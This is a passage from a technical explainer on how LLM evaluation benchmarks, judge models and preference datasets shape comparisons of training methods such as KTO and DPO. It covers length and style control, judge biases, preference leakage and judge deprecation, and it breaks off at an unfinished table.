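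Invented coefficients can reproduce that fall. Suppose all instructions are equally hard, so the instruction term drops out, and every answer is half a standard deviation longer than the opponent's. If $\phi = 0.35$, the length term is 0.35 × tanh(0.5) = 0.162. With a model term of −0.862, the sum is −0.700, and σ(−0.700) = 33.2%. Removing the length term lowers this to σ(−0.862) = 29.7%.

The KTO model fell eight places on the leaderboard after the correction. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that gives much shorter answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The KTO model had been 4 points ahead of it on the raw score but was nearly 11 points behind on the corrected one. A Mistral model that the company Snorkel AI had trained with a different method, DPO, also fell, from 34.9% to 30.0%.

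The correction is an estimate that depends on an assumption about why long answers win. Some answers are long because they contain more useful information, in which case the regression may subtract part of a real advantage. Developers could also try to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues took answers from GPT-4, kept the ones that compared well with the opponent's at a similar length, and cut the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and gave 25.9%. Their added penalty, which keeps $\phi$ small, reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

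### Arena-Hard: 500 prompts and 1,000 verdicts

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Arena, which they sorted into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics with a low average number of them, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Most of the selected prompts involve technical problem-solving, so a method that improves casual conversation may do little to raise a model's Arena-Hard score.

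The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. For each prompt, it repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order, for a total of 1,000 verdicts per model. Clear losses count more than narrow ones, so two models that lose equally often can get different scores.

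A Bradley-Terry fit turns the verdicts into a win rate. Because every model is compared with the same opponent, this rate equals the model's weighted share of wins. The software calculates the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the existing verdicts and recalculating the score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 20.6% with an interval of about ±2 points. Each prompt supplies two verdicts, so 1,000 verdicts contain less information than verdicts from 1,000 separate prompts would.

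### Arena: from votes to ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website where visitors judge language models' answers. In the main mode, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models that the platform chooses. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names.

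No single model serves as the opponent. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give every model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and apply the Bradley-Terry formula to models instead of answers:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

The software calculates the value for each model's strength that best fits all the votes. The platform shows some pairs of models more often than others, so each vote gets a weight that corrects for this.

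To make the numbers look like chess ratings, Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, as LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains. Chess ratings use powers of 10 instead of $e$, so a gap of $D$ points corresponds to

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

For a gap of 100 points, $10^{-0.25}$ is 0.562, so $P$ is 1/1.562, or 64%. A gap of 20 points gives 53%, a difference people would hardly notice in daily use.

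The ratings also depend on how Arena collects and processes votes, which changes over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began in May 2026 to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary one-model chats. In these comparisons, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat had an advantage. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. A quoted rating therefore needs a date. Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena under codenames before deciding which one to publish, which makes selective reporting possible.

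LMArena has published the code that calculates the ratings. Outsiders can use it to compute a leaderboard from the votes the company releases, but these are only some of the votes cast.

### Style control

Human voters are also influenced by length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the rating formula: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For answers from models A and B,

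$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k Z_k\Big), \qquad Z_k \propto \frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

The coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly a style feature affects votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap becomes a length difference of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The style-controlled rating uses only the strengths $\xi$, so it estimates how voters would choose if both answers had the same style.

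Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B and its answers are always twice as long. A 60% win rate corresponds to an input of 0.405 to the σ function. With an invented length coefficient of 0.6, length contributes 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.2 of that input. The remaining 0.205 corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

When Arena introduced the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Arena's *FAQ* still lists style control as part of the rating method, although the company dropped it from its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

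Arena-Hard also has a style-controlled score. Li and colleagues showed its benefits and drawbacks by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct different standing instructions and scoring the answers.

| Instruction to the model | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much formatting as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
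| Never use formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the raw score by nine points, and style control removed the whole gain. Heavy formatting barely raised the raw score, but with style control, the heavily formatted answers scored almost seven points below the model's ordinary ones. The style coefficients describe the average effect of formatting across many models, so they can overcorrect for a particular model. A method that changes formatting may therefore look worse than it is on the style-controlled score, so a careful comparison also reports the raw score.

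### How the opponent changes the size of a gain

A model's win rate depends on its opponent, and so does the apparent size of an improvement. Suppose a new method produces a model that is 0.4 stronger than the old method's model on the Bradley-Terry scale, or about 70 Arena points. The table shows the win rate each model would have against different opponents. The last column divides the new model's advantage in win rate by its standard error for a test of 500 prompts, assuming independent results and simple wins and losses.

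| Opponent | Old method | New method | Advantage | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (3 below the old method) | 95.3% | 96.8% | 1.5 points | 1.2 |
| As strong as the old method | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 points | 3.2 |
| Strong (2 above the old method) | 11.9% | 16.8% | 4.9 points | 2.2 |
| Each other | 40.1% | 59.9% | 9.9 points above 50% | 4.5 |

All four rows describe the same improvement. Against the weak opponent, it looks negligible and would not be statistically significant. Against the strong one, a company could truthfully announce that its win rate had risen by 41%, from 11.9% to 16.8%. The gain in percentage points is largest when the opponent is about as good as the models under test, and it shrinks as the opponent becomes much weaker or stronger.

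Judging the two methods directly against each other is the most sensitive of these tests, because the result has the error of only one win rate. On Mistral-7B, KTO had a win rate of 65.2% against the dataset's answers, and DPO had 60.0%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates imply that KTO would win 55.5% of direct comparisons with DPO. With the same 475 or so prompts, that would be about 2.4 standard errors above 50%, while the published comparison reached only 1.66. A direct comparison might therefore have settled whether KTO was better than DPO on this model, which the paper left open.

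That calculation assumes that one number can describe each model's strength. But a model may do well against one opponent because that opponent has a particular weakness, such as rambling, and may lose this advantage against another. Comparing two methods directly avoids this problem, but the result does not extend to a third method.

### How closely the scores follow human rankings

Developers of automatic tests usually defend them by showing that they rank models much as Arena's voters do. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the number of places by which model $i$ differs between two rankings of $n$ models, and there are no ties, then

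$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Dubois and colleagues reported 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 at its release. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, November 2025) repeated the check with 23 models, using Arena's style-controlled ranking from April 2025. The table compares these results with earlier ones from Dubois and colleagues (first column) and Li and colleagues (second and third columns). The third column uses style-controlled votes on hard English prompts.

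| Test | 2024, 38 models | 2024, 20 models | 2024, 20 models, style-controlled | 2025, 23 models, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.94 | – | – | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.919 | 0.881 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | – | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.905 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | – | – | 0.986 | 0.882 |
| MT-Bench | – | 0.899 | 0.907 | – |

With 23 models, a correlation of 0.905 means a model is typically about three places from its position in the human ranking, and a correlation of 0.746 means it is nearly five places away. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, had a length-controlled score of 44.9% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of Llama-3.1-405B with 39.2%, but Arena's voters ranked the Llama model 52 places higher than Gemma.

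Liu and colleagues suspect that correlations fell because their models were stronger and so harder to rank. AlpacaEval 2's correlation probably also fell partly because it was measured against style-controlled votes, which had already given a lower figure in 2024. Length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation in 2024 but not in 2025, when the raw score did marginally better. The adjustment still protects against padding, but the newer data gives no reason to think it brings the ranking closer to human preferences.

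IFEval uses simple programs instead of a judge to check whether a model has followed precise instructions. In the 2025 study, it had a correlation of 0.919, slightly higher than both benchmarks. This suggests that a test can reproduce the overall ranking by measuring almost anything that stronger models do better, so the high correlation does not make IFEval a measure of general quality.

The main weakness of these correlations, for claims about training methods, is that they come from models that differ greatly in size, age and maker, whereas a comparison of DPO with KTO involves two versions of one model, often a few points apart. A test could rank the 23 models well and still be unreliable for such a pair. Human votes are also an imperfect standard, and agreement with a judge may not mean progress on other goals. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of preference-based methods, found that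 language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### Which tests remain in use in 2026

The opponents in the original tests are now old. By 2025, six of the 23 models that Liu and colleagues examined won more than 75% of their Arena-Hard comparisons, the range where gains begin to shrink. The developers have since released Arena-Hard v2.0. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, it has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. For the hard prompts, the opponent answers come from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

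Researchers who develop training methods have adopted the new version. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a list of published results, includes a training experiment from January 2026. It also shows the model Qwen3-32B at 44.0, compared with 47.5 when a standard Bradley-Terry reward model is used and 55.6 with a newer method, RLBFF. Gorbatovski and colleagues still use AlpacaEval 2 in their 2026 comparison of eight methods. MT-Bench is hard to justify for new method comparisons because it could separate few models even in 2024.

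Arena added new models throughout October 2026. Its rankings are no longer based only on votes on single answers, since a leaderboard launched in June 2026 ranks models partly on how they behave during longer tasks, such as how often they have to retry. But Arena is of limited use for a paper on a training method, because the site would have to host every version of the model and collect thousands of votes on each.

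Scores from the two versions of Arena-Hard cannot be compared directly, although they look alike, because each version tests models against a different opponent. Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4 on the first version against a GPT-4 model from 2023, and DeepSeek R1, a later reasoning model, scored 57.4 on the second against o3-mini. These scores do not show that Claude 3 Opus is the better model.

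## How the choice of judge changes the result

The two versions of Arena-Hard also use different judges, and changing the judge can reverse a result even when the answers stay the same. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 compare the same answers from two versions of Mistral-7B. GPT-4o preferred the first model's answers 55.1% of the time, and Gemini preferred them 36.8%. A company free to choose the judge could truthfully have announced either model as the winner.

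A judge's bias distorts a comparison of two training methods only if it affects the resulting models' answers differently. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares every answer with one of its own. If it favours its own writing, all the tested models lose some wins, but their order may hardly change. A preference for long answers is a bigger problem, because one method may lengthen a model's answers more than another, as DPO did in Contextual AI's experiments without SFT.

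### Order, length and formatting

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured such biases in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, using pairs of answers that people had already ranked. In each test, they changed something that should not matter and counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. In the order test, they moved the better answer from first place to second. In the length test, a language model rewrote the worse answer to be longer and the better one to be shorter. In the formatting test, they gave the worse answer the more attractive layout.

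| Judge | Order | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.8% | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 25.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | 11.2% | 22.1% |

None of these judges is the most robust on all three tests, so a team cannot avoid the problem just by picking a strong model. But the rates overstate the bias of the better judges, because flips in both directions are partly inconsistency, which adds noise to a score without favouring either method. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only two points. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

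In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used pairs of equally good answers, which an unbiased judge should call ties. In the length pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. In the formatting pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used Markdown features such as headings and lists and the other was plain prose. The bias score $b$ is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other. If a tie counts as half a win, the longer or formatted answer's win rate is $(1+b)/2$, shown in brackets.

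| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 (70%) | +0.76 (88%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 (62%) | +0.72 (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 (44%) | +0.68 (84%) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 (72%) | +0.40 (70%) |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 (48%) | +0.10 (55%) |

Suppose two training methods produce models that give the same information, but one model writes in Markdown and the other in plain prose. They would look almost equal with GPT-4o as the judge, but the Markdown model would win 88% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

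People may also find formatted text easier to read, in which case the judges would be right to reward it. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. On average they chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did. The other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Because there were so few pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of 13 to 18 points, depending on how often the two people agreed. The evidence that a judge favors formatting more than people do is therefore convincing for the judges near 97% but uncertain for those near 73%.

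The length scores come from 50 pairs and have margins of error of up to ±0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be due to chance. The difference between Claude and Llama is too large to be explained that way, so a length correction estimated from one judge's verdicts is not necessarily valid for another's.

Soumik found almost no bias from the order of the answers (0.04 or less) when both answers were identical, but this is an easy test because a judge can see that they match and call a tie. Order mattered more when the answers differed. Soumik had each judge compare 400 real pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of the pairs. That share fell to 12.5% when its instructions also included a scoring rubric and asked for step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that order had decided many of the original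 verdicts.

### Self-preference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models judge answers, including their own, to the Arena-Hard prompts. They calculated ratings from each judge's verdicts, then compared the rating each model gave itself with the average it received from the other judges. Self-ratings ranged from 38% lower than the others' average, for GPT-4o, to 90% higher, for GLM-4-Flash, which is made by Zhipu AI, where the researchers worked. On a different set of prompts, the range was narrower, from −21% to +56%.

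These percentages do not translate into points of win rate. Chess-style ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink all the percentages without changing any verdict. The other judges are also an imperfect standard, because if they all undervalue a model, its accurate rating of itself will look like self-preference.

Choosing a more capable judge does not reliably reduce self-preference, the tendency of a model to favor its own outputs. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

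One possible cause is that a language model assigns a high probability to text like its own and, as a judge, may rate probable text as better. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested a similar explanation for another bias, the tendency of most judges to favour answers in English. The bias remained after they accounted for the probability the judge assigned to each answer, so probability explained only part of it.

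Evaluators rarely use a small Mistral model trained with DPO or KTO to judge its own outputs, so self-preference in the strict sense, where a judge favors its own outputs, is a limited threat to claims about training methods. A more common risk is that training teaches the model to write like its judge.

### Preference leakage

Preference leakage occurs when a model gets an inflated score because its judge is related to the model that generated its training data. Li and colleagues call the data-generating model $M_G$, the model trained on its data the student, $M_S$, and the judge $M_J$. If $S_J(y)$ is the score that judge $J$ gives to answer $y$, leakage means that

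$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_S}\big[S_{M_J}(y)\big] > \mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_S}\big[S_{M_{J'}}(y)\big]$$

where $M_J$ is related to $M_G$ and $M_{J'}$ is an unrelated judge that is equally good at recognising quality. In practice, nobody can be sure that two judges are equally good, so researchers have to infer leakage from a pattern in the verdicts.

The generator and the judge can be related in three ways:

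- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B answer all of them. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each model's answers, which gave three students per base model. They started from the pretrained versions because an instruction-tuned model might already have learned from other models' outputs. The three models that wrote the answers then served as judges and compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

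Let $WR(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for the pair is

$$PLS(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i) - AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right), \qquad AVG(i,j) = \frac{WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)}{2}$$

It measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For the two Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval 2, the win rates were:

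| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each judge put its own student 9.15 points above that student's average win rate. Dividing by the averages gives 9.15/45.95 = 0.199 and 9.15/54.05 = 0.169, and the score is their mean, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to how many points the win rate moves when the judge changes, which is 18.3 here.

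| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased even though their scores are near zero. If both prefer the same style, their win rates will match and the score will be zero, however biased they are. The score also can't show which of two judges is more biased. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the human verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least.

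A leakage figure such as 37.1% can also change with the wording of the judges' instructions. When the researchers reworded them, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini with the Mistral students rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, though leakage in that pair was clear under both wordings.

Leakage was lower when the judge was more distantly related to the generator. With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score averaged 23.6% over the two tests when the judge and generator were the same model. It was about 20% when the two were related by inheritance, 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the generator, and 2.8% when it came from an older series by the same company.

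Style seems to account for much of the effect. Judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three generators had trained a student 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%.

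### Leakage through preference labels

SFT copies whole answers, so it is the most likely way to pass on a style. Preference-based methods often take only labels from the stronger model. Li and colleagues tested this with DPO by first training Mistral-7B on human-written answers, then having GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better of two sampled responses to each prompt. After DPO on those choices, the leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The average was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for SFT.

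That is small, but so are many reported gains. SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-Instruct was 1.2 points on Arena-Hard and 4.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Public preference data also often comes from the same model families that judge the tests. For example, GPT-4 labelled the pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2.

The KTO paper's Zephyr models were trained on UltraFeedback, so leakage may account for some of both DPO's and KTO's gains on AlpacaEval 2. The gap between the two methods is less exposed to leakage because both used the same labels, but KTO could still have fitted GPT-4's preferences more closely than DPO did. The leakage experiments can't rule this out because they don't cover KTO. The Mistral-7B win rates are much less exposed, since volunteers wrote and ranked the OpenAssistant answers in the training data.

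Leakage becomes a serious problem when a company trains its model on labels from the judge's model family and compares it with a rival's released model that learned from other data, because the judge's bias then favors only the company's model. Mixing in human-written data reduces leakage only in proportion to the amount added. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose steadily with the share of synthetic data, with no safe threshold.

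The effect may be modest on a leaderboard of very different models. In a list of about 40 models, AlpacaEval 2 ranked three Vicuna models, which had learned from GPT outputs, an average of 1.33 places higher than Arena's voters did. Three models are too few for a firm estimate, but a shift of that size matters far less on such a list than in a comparison between two versions of one model.

### Testing the remedies

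Soumik compared several remedies by checking judges' verdicts against human verdicts on the same 400 MT-Bench pairs. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched. A judge's tie counted as a match only if people had also called a tie.

| Judge | Simple instructions | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning first | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
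| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

Only three of these gains remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons: Claude with reasoning, Claude with all three remedies, and Gemini Flash with all three remedies. No remedy made a clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

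Judging each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, helped a little on MT-Bench but lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing. GPT-4o's agreement with the correct answers fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 83.5% to 76.0%. Soumik's procedure turned disagreements between the two verdicts into ties, and on LLMBar a tie is always wrong. Arena-Hard also judges in both orders but counts both verdicts toward the win rate, which balances out a preference for one position without discarding either verdict. Swapping doubles the number of judgments and does not address length, formatting or leakage.

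Soumik's rubric had the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict. It produced no significant gain on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5% to 58.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more, raising Claude's agreement on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0% and lowering its formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49. Combining all three remedies gave Claude its best MT-Bench result but left its formatting bias at 0.73, so a judge can agree with people more often while remaining just as biased toward Markdown.

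Instructions did even less against leakage. Li and colleagues took comparisons that people had already judged and in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that model than wrongly rejected it. Warning GPT-4 to be impartial raised the difference from 17.8 points to 18.3. Reasoning lowered it to 15.6. Paraphrasing raised it to 18.7, although rewriting had roughly halved leakage in the earlier experiment. Estimating the judge's bias on a separate set of similar comparisons and subtracting it lowered the difference to 7.3, the only large improvement.

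Pooling ratings from several unrelated judges works when their biases point in different directions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings toward the consensus of all ten judges. On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The researchers acknowledge that a consensus can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

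Based on Soumik's bias scores, averaging the verdicts of a panel of all five judges would give a length bias of +0.18, less than half of Llama's +0.44, because Claude and GPT-4o have the opposite length bias. The formatting bias would still be +0.53, because all five judges favour Markdown to some degree. A panel also does not prevent leakage if several of its members are related to the model that labelled the training data.

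Human spot checks can reveal a bias that every model judge shares, if they cover enough prompts. For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ±18 points with 30 human verdicts, ±7 with 200, and ±3 with nearly 1,100. A small check can therefore expose a very unreliable judge but cannot confirm a lead of a few points.

A team can also use human verdicts to correct the model judge's win rate. To do this, the team takes the judge's win rate on all the prompts and adds the average difference between the human and model verdicts on the prompts that people checked. This removes the judge's bias relative to people, but every disagreement adds noise. If people and the judge disagree on more than about a quarter of the prompts, the corrected figure is less precise than the human verdicts alone. GPT-4 and the annotators in the KTO paper disagreed on about a third of the prompts, so the paper's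 214 human comparisons per model are better evidence of human preference than any simple correction of GPT-4's scores would be.

### The case for model judges, and its limits

Cost is the strongest argument for model judges. Soumik estimates that Gemini 2.5 Flash with all three remedies costs about $0.001 per comparison, so judging the 805 AlpacaEval answers would cost less than a dollar. Judging every model from a study with 192 training runs, like each main set-up in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, would take more than 150,000 comparisons and cost about $155. Few research groups could pay people to make that many, so without model judges there would be far fewer controlled studies comparing training methods.

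Model judges can also apply the same procedure to every method, and their overall results are fairly repeatable. Li and colleagues ran the AlpacaEval 2 test for GPT-4o and Gemini three times and got leakage scores within a point of 19.2%. Individual verdicts are less consistent with one another. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B grade answers on a five-point scale and also compare them in pairs. The grades and comparisons conflicted for 23.3% of the pairs. Some of these conflicts arose only because a five-point scale gives many unequal answers the same grade, and a finer scale that used the judge's probabilities reduced the figure to 14.9%. The Bradley-Terry formula behind many scores assumes that a judge's preferences form a consistent order, but in 15.2% of the groups of answers tested they did not, mostly because of ties.

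The third argument is that model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues reported agreement above 80% for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. Soumik's figures of 58% to 71% are lower partly because ties count as a separate verdict. The three annotators in the leakage study agreed with each other only 78.6% of the time.

Average agreement is a weak defence, however, because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts and a consistent bias does not. Zhou and colleagues' tests of twelve biases included reward models, which often choose the winners and losers in preference data. Two of these models were 83.0% and 83.1% accurate on unaltered pairs, but when the researchers introduced irrelevant changes, one got 11.4% of its previously correct verdicts wrong and the other 23.3%. Researchers have also shown that some judges can give high scores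 to answers with no useful content.

### When a judge model is no longer available

Companies eventually shut down old models, including those that judged published results. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judged AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard. OpenAI shut down GPT-4-0613, the judge in the KTO paper, on 23 October 2026, according to the third-party list *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*. OpenAI has set 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard v2.0, and for the version of GPT-4o in the leakage study. After a shutdown, a model no longer accepts requests through OpenAI's standard interface, although some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access.

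A published score becomes harder to check, though no less accurate, when its judge is no longer available. The opponent answers are saved text and remain usable. If the researchers also saved the individual verdicts, others can still recalculate the confidence intervals or run McNemar's test. But they can't rerun the judge to see whether it repeats its verdicts, or add a new method to the old results table. A fair comparison then requires a new judge to assess every method again, using saved answers or models that can still generate them.

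For KTO, outsiders can do this with the Llama and Pythia models that Contextual AI released. If KTO's advantage over DPO turned out smaller, they would not know whether chance had inflated the original result or the change of judge had reduced the advantage. Judging the same answers with both judge models before the old one is shut down would help to show which. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, which leaves three months for such a test.

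Gemini 1.5 was no longer available when Li and colleagues ran the leakage study's rewriting experiment, so they used Gemini 2.0 as a judge instead. Before any rewriting, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 17.5%, close to the 18.4% and 18.6% on AlpacaEval 2 in the main experiment, so this finding does not seem to depend on one version of the judge.

A judge with downloadable weights avoids the problem because anyone can keep a copy. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3-70B matched the human verdicts on MT-Bench 65.0% of the time, as often as GPT-4o did with simple instructions.

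## How the choice of training and test data changes the result

Even with an unbiased judge, the result of comparing two training methods depends on the preference data used to train the models and the prompts used to test them. The company reporting the result usually chooses both.

### What preference datasets contain

The evidence for KTO comes mostly from four public datasets, which differ in who wrote the answers and who chose between them.

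| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Who chose between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Anthropic's language models | Paid crowdworkers |
| SHP | Reddit users | Other Reddit users, through their votes |
| OpenAssistant | Mostly volunteers | Other volunteers |
| UltraFeedback | 17 language models, from GPT-4 to Pythia-12B | GPT-4, which scored several aspects of each answer |

When many people supply the labels, some labels will contradict others. One annotator may prefer short answers and another thorough ones, and no single model can satisfy both. Using a single AI judge avoids these disagreements, but the model then learns that judge's preferences, which can lead to preference leakage.

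*DCRM* (2025) sorts datasets by where the two answers in a pair come from. In OpenAssistant they come from different people, and in UltraFeedback from different models. A model trained on such pairs may learn to tell one writer's style from another's instead of what makes an answer good. Developers can reduce this risk by sampling both answers from the model they are about to train, as Meng and colleagues did with their two instruction-tuned starting models. Some developers avoid the cost of labelling by assuming that the stronger of two models always wrote the better answer, but this mislabels every pair in which the weaker model did better.

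Wrong or inconsistent labels are common. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score the answers in five public datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, its scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. The other 20–30% includes many pairs with nearly equal answers or doubtful labels, but these labels aren't all wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too.

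Ethayarajh and colleagues expect KTO to handle noisy labels better than DPO. They argue that SHP and OpenAssistant combine feedback from many people whose preferences probably conflict, and that even AI labels can be inconsistent. One could test the expected advantage of KTO directly by reversing different known shares of the labels in a clean dataset and training both methods on each version.

### Fourteen datasets and one starting model

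Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured how much the data matters compared with the method. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model that had been through SFT, and trained it with DPO on 14 sets of preference pairs. UltraFeedback accounts for two of the 14 because they derived its labels in two ways. They ran 11 tests, grouped them into six categories and averaged the category scores. The table shows some of the results, and the average also includes factual knowledge, reasoning and coding.

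| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
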